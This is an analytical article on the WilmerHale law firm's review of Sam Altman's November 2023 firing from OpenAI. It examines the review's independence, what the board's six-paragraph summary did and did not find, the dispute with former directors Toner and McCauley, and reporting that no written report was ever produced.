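# The WilmerHale review of Sam Altman's November 2023 firing from OpenAI

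## Why OpenAI commissioned an outside review

The WilmerHale review was a large American law firm's investigation of why the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Altman returned about five days later, and on 8 December a committee of directors hired WilmerHale. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings, announced its full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat on the board. It has not published a full report.

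A board with suspicions about its chief executive would ordinarily bring in investigators before deciding what to do. At OpenAI, one set of directors fired Altman, a deal brought him back, and a second set of directors then commissioned a review of the firing and the reasons for it. Much of the later argument about the review comes from this odd order of events.

### A nonprofit board that could fire the chief executive

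OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs general tasks better than people do, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it restructured to raise capital, and Microsoft became its largest investor, but the nonprofit kept control. In announcing Altman's departure, OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities". Most of the nonprofit's directors were independent, and the independent directors held no equity. The board's first duty was to the mission, and it could dismiss the chief executive without consulting Microsoft or other investors. Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*, noted that this arrangement drew criticism.

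Four directors used that power on Friday 17 November: Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI has since called them the prior Board. In their public post, the November 17 statement, they wrote that after a "deliberative review process" they had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered their work. They gave no example. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, as chairman, and he quit the company the same day.

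The board accused Altman of dishonesty without citing a specific incident, which left almost everyone outside the boardroom guessing why he was fired. According to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella testified years later in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he never got a specific explanation beyond the public wording.

Altman went to OpenAI's offices that Sunday to negotiate his return, but the talks broke down. The interim chief executive, Mira Murati, had by then moved to rehire him, and the prior Board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Altman agreed to join Microsoft. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter in which, as Metz reported, they threatened to quit unless he came back.

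Investors added to the pressure. Vinod Khosla, an early backer, wrote that the directors' misapplied "religion of 'effective altruism'" could have delayed the benefits of AI. Toner later told *The Wall Street Journal* that an OpenAI lawyer had warned her that the company might collapse, and that she would breach her legal duties as a director if she did not resign immediately. Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members* that Toner considered the warning an "intimidation tactic".

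Late on Tuesday 21 November the two sides reached an agreement in principle. The Day reported the terms in *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board members*. Altman would return as chief executive but not as a director. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board. D'Angelo would stay, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce who had chaired Twitter's board, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. The two sides also agreed to an independent investigation.

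### How the review became part of the settlement

Shear had made the first public promise of an investigation. On Monday 20 November, hours into the job, Shear (2023) posted a thirty-day plan that began with hiring an independent investigator to examine "the entire process leading up to this point" and "generate a full report". He wrote that the directors had assured him they had not acted over any specific disagreement on safety, but that the removal had been handled very badly and had damaged trust in the company. An investigator following that plan would have examined the directors' conduct at least as closely as Altman's.

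The deal ended Shear's tenure two days later, but the plan for an investigation remained. Reports differ on who agreed to it. *The Day*, relying on an anonymous source, reported that the board agreed to an investigation of all aspects of recent events, including Altman's role. Wodecki (2023), citing *The Verge*, wrote in *Sam Altman Returns as OpenAI CEO* that Altman agreed to an internal investigation of his conduct. It is therefore unclear which side asked for the investigation and which conceded it. Both had reasons to want one. The departing directors had made a grave charge and were about to lose any power to back it up, while Altman was returning with the charge unresolved.

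The commitment to an outside investigation predated the new board, although the new board did the hiring. The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members* summarises Taylor and Summers' later reply to criticism from Toner and McCauley, in which they pointed out that the new board had ordered the investigation after taking office.

Altman publicly welcomed the review. When *The Verge* asked why the board had fired him, he avoided a direct answer and pointed to the upcoming investigation. BGR's *Sam Altman Won't Explain Why OpenAI Fired Him* quotes his reply, "I very much welcome that," to which he added that he looked forward to learning more. The answer was gracious, and it also gave him a reason not to discuss the charge. In her *Journal* interview in early December, Toner attributed the firing to a lack of trust but declined to go into specifics.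 The public was therefore waiting for the investigators to provide the facts.

On 29 November, the day OpenAI formally confirmed Altman's return, Altman and Taylor each wrote to the staff. Altman expected Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo to be "overseeing an independent review of recent events". Taylor promised an "independent committee of the Board to oversee a review of the recent events", which described the committee as independent but not the review. Neither man mentioned Altman's conduct, which both press accounts had reported would be part of the investigation, or repeated Shear's promise of a full report.

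This may just be a chairman's careful wording, but it drew criticism at the time. *OpenAI: Altman Returns*, a commentary on the web forum LessWrong, called Taylor's words on the review "weaker than I would like" and said they raised the probability that the new board would not get, or would not share, a true explanation.

### How a law firm investigates for a board

In reviews of this kind, directors usually form a committee, ideally of people who played no part in the events, and the committee hires an outside law firm. The lawyers collect emails, messages, minutes and other documents, and interview the people involved. They cannot compel anyone to cooperate. Employees tend to cooperate because their employer expects it, but a director who has left can decline. The lawyers then brief the committee on their findings, in writing or aloud, and the committee decides what to recommend to the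 rest of the board. OpenAI's review followed this general pattern. In its March 2024 summary, OpenAI wrote that WilmerHale briefed the Special Committee several times on the review's progress and conclusions.

The committee is the client, so it decides who reads the results. Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court and public view. The client may release everything, nothing, or a summary in its own words. The lawyers cannot publish their findings without its permission, and the witnesses have no right to a copy. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts. A court can still make a witness testify about what happened in a boardroom, even when it cannot learn what the witness told the company's lawyers about it.

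Jason de Bretteville, a lawyer who advises boards, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle* (2023) that boards prefer law firms to other investigators because of legal privilege. A firm can identify a company's internal problems while the privilege shields what it finds. De Bretteville added that publicising the findings is generally not in a company's interest. A company needs no special reason to keep them private, though some are made public. The same article mentions a civil rights audit of Starbucks that Covington & Burling published.

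### The choice of WilmerHale

Taylor announced the appointment on 8 December. He and Summers had interviewed "several leading law firms", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023), and chosen two WilmerHale lawyers, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin, both senior partners in the firm's New York office. Sahni, a former federal prosecutor in Manhattan, was weeks from becoming the firm's managing partner. His clients that year included Caroline Ellison, Sam Bankman-Fried's deputy, who cooperated with prosecutors in the fraud case over the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

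WilmerHale had extensive experience with this kind of work. In 2021, the video game maker Activision Blizzard hired the firm to examine its culture after accusations of sexual harassment. WilmerHale lawyers had also coached the presidents of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania for a congressional hearing held three days before Taylor's announcement. Both presidents gave narrow, legalistic answers about antisemitism, and the Pennsylvania president resigned within days.

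Lawyers who spoke to Bloomberg Law in December 2023 disagreed about the investigation's purpose. Simon Gaugush, a former federal prosecutor then at the firm Carlton Fields, said it "feels more like a showpiece", meant to restore confidence among investors and employees upset by the firing. James Park, who teaches corporate governance at UCLA, thought WilmerHale would help the new board make credible decisions by shedding light on the firing. He also thought OpenAI might have less room for secrecy than most companies, because regulators were scrutinising its partnership with Microsoft and silence would make it look as if it had something to hide. Bloomberg Law called it a "key question" whether WilmerHale would write a report at all.

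Gaugush was speaking less than two weeks after the hiring and offered no evidence about how Sahni and Levin were doing their job. His remark is about OpenAI's motive, and a board can want an inquiry mainly for reassurance even if it orders a thorough one. The remark has some force because OpenAI had already reinstated Altman, the man under investigation, and its new chairman had listed the review among the steps that would "further stabilize" the organisation.

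### Who sat on the Special Committee

The Special Committee did not name its members in its March 2024 summary. Taylor had named them three months earlier, in his 8 December update to the messages that he and Altman had sent the staff, which described "a committee consisting of Bret Taylor and Larry Summers". D'Angelo, whom Altman had listed as one of the overseers, was not on it. The update shows only who was on the committee when the work began, but it is OpenAI's own account and the best evidence available.

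Leaving D'Angelo off the committee made sense because he had voted to fire Altman and would have been judging his own decision. Taylor and Summers were not directors on 17 November and had no part in the firing, so they were independent in that sense.

Independence can also mean having nothing to lose from an unwelcome answer, and by that test Taylor and Summers look less independent. Both owed their seats to the deal that restored Altman, and Altman had helped to pick them. In a text thread from 21 November, later an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit, he discussed possible directors with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives. By the evening, GeekWire reported, Altman was proposing a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, objected that Summers was "so mercurial" and too risky. Altman replied that he would accept the arrangement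 given his conversations with Summers, and asked the Microsoft executives whether they could live with it. Nadella asked to call Summers that night.

Altman, the subject of the investigation, had proposed the two people who would oversee it, Taylor and Summers, and had cleared them with Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Eight days later, in his message to the staff, he thanked them for having "put their lives on hold" to support the mission. The thread does not show that they were loyal to him. He wrote of the arrangement, "It's bullshit but i want to save this," which sounds like a concession, and the prior board had to accept the same names before there could be a deal. Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored Microsoft's suggestions. But if Taylor and Summers had concluded that Altman must leave, they would have undone the settlement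 that seated them and risked a second staff revolt. Even acting in good faith, they were under heavy pressure not to reach that conclusion.

Taylor and D'Angelo also had commercial ties to OpenAI. *OpenAI has 'full confidence' in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, an Associated Press story republished by Value the Markets, reports that Taylor's new startup, Sierra, and D'Angelo's Quora both ran chatbots that relied in part on OpenAI's technology. This seems minor next to the deal itself. Customers want a stable supplier and so have a reason to dislike upheaval, but that hardly determines what they think of Altman's candour.

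The board's small size mattered more. The Special Committee made its recommendation to the "full Board", which consisted of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo until OpenAI announced three more directors alongside the summary. Unless the committee's membership had changed, two of those three directors were considering a recommendation they had made themselves. The third, D'Angelo, was not on the committee because he had voted to fire Altman, but he still had a say in the decision.

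When he became chair, Taylor (2023) posted that he intended "to step away" once the board had finished its transitional tasks. A chairman who plans to leave has less reason to keep the chief executive happy. But Taylor was still chairing the nonprofit's board when Nadella testified, and Summers remained a director until November 2025.

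## What the March 2024 summary found

OpenAI published the summary on Friday 8 March 2024, exactly three months after the Special Committee hired WilmerHale. It is six paragraphs long, about 400 words. The committee issued it in its own name, so the sentences beginning "WilmerHale found" are a client's account of its lawyers' conclusions. The firm did not immediately respond when Associated Press reporters O'Brien and Hadero asked for comment that day.

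### What WilmerHale examined

According to OpenAI, the lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents, evaluated "various corporate actions" and conducted "dozens of interviews" with members of the prior Board, its advisers, OpenAI executives and "other pertinent witnesses". They also briefed the committee several times. The committee did not mention a written report, but OODA Loop's news brief *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* says the lawyers submitted one that day.

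The figures suggest a substantial effort, but they are hard to assess. The committee gave no exact number of interviews, named no witnesses, and did not say whether the lawyers had interviewed Altman. It wrote that "many" employees cooperated, but not how many declined. A few months later, Taylor and Summers named two participants in a letter to *The Economist*, writing that Toner and McCauley had both provided "ample input".

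Some people doubted that witnesses could speak freely. *The Washington Post* reported that one person WilmerHale interviewed said the firm offered no way to share information confidentially. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quoted the report in *OpenAI The Board Expands* and concluded that the new board had little interest in finding wrongdoing. Axios' *Sam Altman returns to OpenAI's board* (2024) says Altman's critics also worried that current employees might fear reprisals.

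The *Post* relied on a single anonymous witness, and a law firm cannot easily promise to keep what witnesses say secret from its own client. The concern is still reasonable because Altman was running the company throughout the review, and an employee with damaging information about him had an obvious reason not to share it.

The scope of the review is also unclear. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer whom Mowshowitz quotes, had heard that WilmerHale was looking narrowly at the firing. The committee described a broader review, in which WilmerHale evaluated management and governance issues that people had raised with the prior Board and others that the firm identified itself. But the committee did not name any of these issues or report what WilmerHale concluded about them.

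### Why the prior Board fired Altman

WilmerHale found that a "breakdown in trust" between the prior Board and Altman "precipitated the events of November 17". This explains the firing but not what caused the breakdown. Directors can lose trust in a chief executive because he lied to them or because they became suspicious without good reason, and the phrase covers both. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, pointed out that OpenAI had not explained what caused the loss of trust or how it led to a dismissal. According to OODA Loop, Taylor told reporters that it was "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman".

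WilmerHale also found that the prior Board expected the firing to ease "internal management challenges", which the committee did not describe. Shortly before the summary came out, *The New York Times* reported that Murati and Sutskever had each taken concerns about Altman's leadership to directors in October 2023, and that some directors feared both would leave if nothing changed. In a message to her team, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Murati denied ever going to the board about Altman and said she had only answered directors who asked her for feedback. WilmerHale may have meant the problems the *Times* reported, but the committee's wording is too general to confirm it.

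The lawyers also concluded that the November 17 statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". The directors had therefore given their real reason in public: they believed Altman had not been consistently candid with them. That finding counts against the theory, common in November 2023, that the charge was a cover for some other quarrel.

WilmerHale also ruled out several rumoured reasons for the firing. It found that the directors had not acted out of worry about whether OpenAI's products were safe or secure, how fast the company was developing its technology, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and business partners. The finding on safety is consistent with the assurance the directors had given Shear in November.

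That list describes the directors' motives. WilmerHale's finding that they did not act over finances does not mean the finances were in order. *The Washington Post* nevertheless reported, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that according to OpenAI the firm "did not find any problems" with product safety, finances or statements to investors. OpenAI's published text does not go that far. The same article noted that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, was investigating whether OpenAI had misled its investors, which WilmerHale's finding about motives could not settle.

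In a later letter to *The Economist*, Taylor and Summers wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern "necessitated" replacing Altman. They cited the list of excluded motives as proof, but that list concerns why the directors acted, not whether they had to. The finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" would have supported their claim better.

The list also omits statements to the board, the subject of the original charge. A commenter on *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* observed that Toner had accused Altman of dishonesty towards the board, and that directors are not investors, customers or business partners. Safety could also have come into the dispute indirectly. Directors might fire a chief executive for giving them false information about safety procedures without having any view on whether the product was dangerous. Mowshowitz argued in the post itself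 that Altman kept safety matters, among other things, from the board. The summary's wording could still be accurate even if he is right.

### How the prior Board carried out the firing

WilmerHale's criticism of the prior Board was about procedure. It found that the directors acted on "an abridged timeframe", gave key stakeholders no advance notice, held no full inquiry, and gave Altman no opportunity to address their concerns. Axios reported that Microsoft learned of the firing one minute before the public did.

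This is hard to reconcile with the November 17 statement, which WilmerHale called accurate and in which the directors claimed to have followed a "deliberative review process." The two descriptions can both be true, because four people can deliberate among themselves for weeks without gathering evidence systematically or putting their case to the person they plan to fire. Still, many readers of the November statement must have pictured something closer to an investigation.

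WilmerHale also found that the prior Board did not anticipate that the firing would destabilise the company. Taylor told reporters that the review had concluded the board "acted in good faith". The summary does not use that phrase, though the finding suggests as much, and also suggests that the directors lacked foresight. Mowshowitz thought that, in hindsight, their expectation looked like "a truly epic error". He acknowledged that dismissed chief executives very rarely fight back as Altman did, citing Uber and WeWork as examples, but he thought the directors should have known that Altman would.

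### Permitted but not required

The two findings that matter most for Altman are that the prior Board "acted within its broad discretion to terminate Mr. Altman" and that "his conduct did not mandate removal".

WilmerHale found that the prior board had discretion to fire Altman, but that his conduct did not mandate removal. These findings are consistent because discretion allows a board to choose among several courses, whereas a mandate leaves only one. The prior board acted within its powers when it fired Altman, but it would also have been allowed to keep him, and the new board could leave him in his job.

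Several news reports blurred the distinction. Deliso (2024), in *Sam Altman to remain as CEO of OpenAI, rejoin board*, wrote for ABC News that, according to the board, WilmerHale had found that the removal "wasn't warranted". Gerut, in *Fortune*, wrote that the findings absolved the directors but also held that they "should not have fired Altman". By the committee's account, WilmerHale reached neither of the quoted conclusions. A removal that is not required may well be warranted. The opening sentence of Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) is more careful than the headline, stating that the inquiry had cleared Altman of wrongdoing "that would have mandated being fired".

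The committee did not explain what standard WilmerHale used to decide that Altman's conduct did not mandate his removal, so it is unclear how much the finding clears him of. WilmerHale might have asked whether the law required the directors to dismiss him. That would be a very high bar, because company law generally leaves the choice of chief executive to the board, even after serious misconduct. WilmerHale might instead have asked whether any responsible board would have felt bound to dismiss him, and a serious deception could well meet that standard. The table applies the findings to three versions of what might have happened.

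| What might have happened | Could the board fire him? | Did it have to? | Does the wording exclude this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman seriously and deliberately deceived the board | Yes | It depends on the standard | Only if the standard makes removal compulsory for such deception |
| Altman was less than candid about minor matters | Yes | No | No |
| The directors misunderstood him and wrongly believed he had misled them | Yes, if they had honestly lost trust in him | No | No |

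The wording rules out at most the first case. The other two are both consistent with everything the committee published, but they have very different implications for Altman's honesty.

### Whether Altman misled the board

People on both sides have tried to infer an answer from the summary anyway. One commenter on *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* guessed that "telling lies to the board would mandate removal" and reasoned that, if so, WilmerHale's finding suggests the lawyers found no evidence of lies. The commenter added that Toner and McCauley had published no evidence of outright lies, and that whatever they shared privately in November 2023 had not persuaded key stakeholders.

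The conclusion follows if the premise is true, but the premise is a guess about WilmerHale's standard. Mowshowitz holds a version of it. He wrote that a chief executive who lies to try to control the board must be fired, and he believes Altman did this by misrepresenting directors' views to one another in order to remove Toner. Anyone who holds both beliefs has to conclude that WilmerHale either missed the lies or applied a more lenient standard. After the summary came out, Mowshowitz wrote that the investigation had probably not been a real one.

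The Special Committee did not report that WilmerHale had cleared Altman of misleading the prior Board. If the firm had done so, the committee could have said it in one sentence, which would have answered the November charge directly and helped the company with investors, staff and the press. The committee may have had a legal reason for leaving this out, or the lawyers may never have tried to settle the question. But the omission makes it less likely that they cleared him on this point, which is another reason to be wary of the favourable reading.

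In their November 17 statement, the directors wrote that Altman was not consistently candid. WilmerHale found that the statement accurately recounted the board's "decision and rationales". The lawyers could confirm that the directors had reached this conclusion about Altman without agreeing with it.

The finding implies that the four directors sincerely believed the charge, which gives it some indirect support because they had worked with Altman. That support is weaker because WilmerHale also found that they had not conducted a full inquiry or heard his side. Going by the published wording, WilmerHale took no position on whether Altman had misled them.

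### The directors' "full confidence"

The strongest support for Altman in OpenAI's announcement came from the directors. OpenAI did not attribute any recommendation about his future to WilmerHale. After reviewing the firm's findings, the Special Committee recommended that the full board endorse the 21 November decision to rehire Altman and Brockman. The board then expressed its "full confidence" in both men. "We have unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI," Taylor said.

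WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct had not required his dismissal. This allowed the board to keep him but did not oblige it to. The directors still had to judge whether he was the right person to lead OpenAI from then on, and they could weigh his abilities, the loyalty of the staff and the risk of another upheaval. The decision was unanimous, with support from D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman less than four months earlier. D'Angelo may have changed his mind about Altman's candour, or he may have thought that keeping Altman was now best for the company whatever had happened before.

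The announcement was also more favorable to Brockman than the findings required. The summary contains no finding about his conduct and does not explain why the prior Board removed him as chairman. Taylor told reporters that trust had broken down between the prior Board and "Sam and Greg", but the summary describes a breakdown only with Altman.

Altman joined Taylor on the press call, and *The Washington Post* reported that the two sat side by side while Taylor presented the results of the investigation. "I'm pleased this whole thing is over," Altman said, and he thanked Taylor, Summers and WilmerHale for their thoroughness. He also complained that "people with an agenda" had leaked information to harm the company.

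In a post the same day, Altman admitted something the committee had not. He wrote that he had believed a former director was harming OpenAI, and that he should have handled the situation "with more grace and care". He did not name the director or say what he himself had done. Mowshowitz took the director to be Toner and thought it implausible that the dispute had played no important part in the firing. Altman's apology is consistent with that account, but he conceded only that he had handled the disagreement badly.

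### Changes to the board and its rules

The same day, the board announced that Altman would rejoin it, along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a physician and former chief executive of the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. The four joined Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, bringing the board to seven members.

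Gerut reported that Brockman would also rejoin the board, but this appears to be a mistake. OpenAI (2024) listed Altman and the three newcomers in its separate post on the appointments and did not mention Brockman. Reuters' *Factbox-Who are OpenAI's new board members?* (2024) gives the same four names. The confusion may have come from the board's statement of confidence in "Sam and Greg", which was about their management jobs.

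Mowshowitz objected that none of the three new directors seemed to have technical knowledge of AI or a known view on its most extreme risks, and he thought such a board would usually let Altman do as he liked. He granted that they had no known strong ties to Altman and had a standing that the prior board had lacked. Critics cited by Axios saw Altman's return as the larger problem because they expected employees to find it harder to raise concerns.

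The board also adopted new corporate governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created additional committees, including one on mission and strategy. It set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. "The board is not done enhancing the governance of this organization," Taylor told reporters.

OpenAI did not connect any of these measures to a particular finding. The committee did not report that staff had struggled to bring complaints to the directors, which would explain the hotline, or that the old conflict-of-interest policy had missed a conflict, which would explain strengthening it. The *New York Times* article had mentioned that some members of the prior Board were concerned about the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that Altman had started, and that concern may be one reason for the new policy.

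On 8 May 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman asking for all of OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies since 2015, as part of an investigation into conflicts of interest between nonprofits and startups. The letter cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the prior board had acted partly because it knew so little about Altman's personal investments, and that the new board had responded by creating an audit committee to review directors' and officers' potential conflicts. According to the letter, OpenAI had disclosed no details of that review. OpenAI's March 2024 announcement named only the mission and strategy committee. If the *Journal*'s account is right, Altman's investments were among the causes of the "loss of trust". The concerns that WilmerHale ruled out as causes do not include personal conflicts of interest or statements to the board.

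## The dispute over the missing full report

Toner and McCauley issued a joint statement on the day OpenAI published the summary, which Mowshowitz's post on thezvi reproduces. They wished the new board success and hoped it would hold OpenAI to its mission. They added that, as they had told the investigators, "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". O'Brien and Hadero called this a parting shot.

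Toner and McCauley did not name Altman or describe an incident, but most readers would have understood that they meant him. Their statement shows that two of the four people who fired him had raised deception with WilmerHale, yet the committee published no finding on whether he had misled the prior Board. Mowshowitz took them to mean that the investigation had not done its job. He also regretted that they still seemed "unable or unwilling to share any details", which left outsiders knowing little more than they had in November.

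### What Toner and McCauley alleged

On Sunday 26 May 2024, *The Economist* ran a guest article in which the two former board members argued from their experience at OpenAI that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes their conclusion that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They stood by the firing, and *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (The Star, 2024) reports that they saw Altman's return to the board as one of several bad signs for the company. The Decoder reported that they also accused him of working against the board's oversight and fostering a "toxic culture of lying", and that Toner criticised OpenAI for not publishing the full results of WilmerHale's review.

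Two days later the podcast *The TED AI Show* released an interview that Toner had recorded a few weeks earlier. She described it as her first long interview since the investigation closed, and in it she gave some of the specifics she had declined to give in December. She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. She also said the directors had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. According to Toner, after she co-wrote a paper in October 2023 that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with its rival Anthropic's, Altman "started lying to other board members" to push her out. By then, she said, the directors were already talking seriously about firing him.

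Toner also said the board had not acted sooner because Altman had an "innocuous-sounding explanation" whenever the directors raised a concern. It took years of this for all four to conclude that they could not believe what he told them. Her case against him therefore rests on the accumulation of episodes, each of which has an innocent reading and may not look like grounds for dismissal by itself. Such a case is hard to assess without comparing what Altman said on different occasions. WilmerHale was in a position to make that comparison, but the committee's six paragraphs do not include it.

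Some of Toner's allegations could be checked easily. The directors' emails from November 2022 would show whether anyone had told them about ChatGPT. On the alleged attempt to remove her, *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that directors compared notes on their separate conversations with Altman and concluded that he had given one of them a false impression of another's views about Toner. If those notes survive, they are better evidence than anything either side has published. The former directors have not released them, so OpenAI is not solely responsible for the shortage of public evidence. They may have had legal reasons, since directors usually owe a company confidentiality after they leave.

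### The reply by Taylor and Summers

Taylor and Summers replied in *The Economist* on Thursday 30 May (Business Insider, *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman*, 2024). They wrote, "We do not accept the claims," and regretted that Toner kept returning to "issues that were thoroughly examined by the WilmerHale-led review".

They first defended the process. They noted that they had commissioned the review and that Toner and McCauley had contributed to it, and wrote that they had "carefully considered" what the two women told the lawyers. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks nobody listened to the people who fired Altman. They added that the prior board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to become directors, which makes it awkward for Toner and McCauley to object to the two men who ran the review.

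They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project built on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That explains why an executive might not have thought the launch worth a board meeting, and nobody in November 2022 expected ChatGPT to become one of the fastest-growing products in history. But they were disputing the launch's importance, and their explanation is compatible with Toner's complaint that the directors found out about it from Twitter.

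They also vouched for Altman themselves. The Star quotes them as writing that, in six months of almost daily contact with the company, they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". This is weak evidence about the earlier period, though presumably sincere. Altman had just survived a dismissal for lack of candour, and the new directors were overseeing an investigation of it, so he had good reason to be forthcoming with them whether or not he had been with their predecessors.

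Toner said that Altman had lied to the board, and Taylor and Summers replied that WilmerHale had examined the matter thoroughly. If it had, the lawyers must have either reached a view on whether she was right or decided that they could not tell, and Taylor and Summers knew which. They could have said so in the letter, as they did about safety, but they instead asked readers to accept that the question was closed. I think most of the later argument about disclosure goes back to this exchange, because after it OpenAI was citing the review to rebut Toner while withholding the findings needed to support that rebuttal.

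### Complaints from outside the company

Critics with no stake in the firing had been making three separate complaints since March, and they are not equally strong.

One complaint was that WilmerHale had looked at too little. Before the summary came out, Gwern had predicted in *An OA update* that the lawyers would clear Altman without examining matters such as his earlier departure from Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. OpenAI's answer is in the summary, where the Special Committee wrote that it had given WilmerHale the "resources and authority necessary to conduct a comprehensive review". A review of a firing also needs limits, and the prior Board's accusations were not about Altman's conduct at a previous company. The complaint is stronger for his years at OpenAI, because Toner alleged a long pattern there. It is not publicly known whether the lawyers went back that far.

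Critics also objected that the client had written the summary. Boards often do this, and there is little reason to suspect Taylor and Summers of inventing findings. WilmerHale would probably have protected its reputation by objecting if the summary had misstated its conclusions, and there is no sign that it objected. But the client still chose which findings to include and how to phrase them, and it could have left some out without saying anything false that WilmerHale would need to correct.

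The complaint about evidence is the hardest to answer, because the committee described no incident, quoted no document and gave no reasons for any of its conclusions. The defence is that the review was serious and done by people with no history at OpenAI. Even Mowshowitz, who doubted that it was a real investigation, accepted that the lawyers might have found something too serious to ignore, and that Altman had reason to be careful until they finished. These are reasons to trust the lawyers, but readers still can't see the evidence for the lawyers' conclusions.

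People on both sides assumed that a full report existed. Gwern saw an 85 per cent chance that OpenAI would not release it, and thought *The New York Times* was already printing leaks from it. Mowshowitz wrote that it was unlikely to appear that year.

### The finding that no written report exists

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in *The New Yorker*, based on a year and a half of work and interviews with more than a hundred people. They reported that WilmerHale had never produced a written report, a finding Tech Brew repeated in its account of the article. In The Verge's podcast episode *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow said that he and Marantz had "confirmed that this was kept to oral briefings", and that the public received only an 800-word press release. That count must include the news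 about the new directors. Farrow said that many of the legal experts he consulted found this lack of a written report extraordinary, and that many people inside OpenAI found it shocking.

Farrow did not name his sources for this on the podcast, but other evidence fits his account. The committee's summary mentions briefings but no report. When Farrow asked Altman who had received the oral briefing, Altman answered without disputing that it was oral. However, the OODA Loop news brief said the lawyers submitted a report on the day of the announcement, and Bloomberg Law attributed the findings to "a report based on a monthslong investigation". Both may have meant the summary, and Farrow's account is better supported.

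Farrow also said that the departing directors had demanded the investigation as a condition of leaving. Press accounts from November 2023 had left it unclear which side asked for it. If he is right, the directors who most wanted the review left the board to get it, and so had no say in whether the lawyers put their findings in writing.

Accounts also differ on who received the briefings. Farrow asked Altman whether anyone had besides the two directors who oversaw the review. Altman said he believed that everyone who joined the board afterwards had. A person with direct knowledge told the reporters that this was a lie. Farrow thought it appeared to be untrue, but said Altman might have been misinformed. He also said that some board members were already complaining that they should have been briefed.

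In March 2024 OpenAI announced that the board had expressed full confidence in Altman "based on the record developed by WilmerHale". But there was no written report, and only Taylor and Summers were briefed, so it is hard to see what record D'Angelo or the incoming directors could have consulted beyond what those two told them.

Farrow described the review as part of a wider pattern of people at OpenAI preferring not to document things. His other example was a director who seemingly wanted to vote against the company's conversion to a for-profit structure. A lawyer in the meeting warned that opposing it might attract too much scrutiny, and the minutes record an abstention. OpenAI disputes that account.

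### What changes without a report

For two years critics had asked OpenAI to publish the full report. If no such report exists, OpenAI cannot publish it, and it could have refused in March 2024 without having to explain what it was withholding. OpenAI could still ask WilmerHale to write one, but the lawyers would be working long after the events, from the documents and whatever interview notes they kept, and everyone involved would know what the board had announced.

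Without a full written report, the summary is also harder to check. When a client condenses its lawyers' report, the full text ordinarily survives, and a later board, regulator or judge may compare the two. The sentences beginning "WilmerHale found" can't be checked this way. Someone who wants to know what standard the lawyers used for conduct that would "mandate removal" has to ask the people who were in the room and rely on their memories.

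Farrow pointed out that if OpenAI sells shares to the public, investors could demand the underlying documentation under section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect a company's books and records. They might obtain minutes of the committee's meetings, if anyone took them, but they could not obtain a report because nobody wrote one.

The emails and messages that WilmerHale read presumably still exist, and the witnesses can still talk. But the lawyers' own account of how they got from that evidence to their conclusions is missing.

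### The Enron comparison

Farrow contrasted the OpenAI review with the investigations of Enron and WorldCom, two companies brought down by accounting fraud. The published reports of those investigations ran to hundreds of pages. He credited both to WilmerHale, but a predecessor firm, Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering, did the work before merging with Hale and Dorr in 2004 to form WilmerHale.

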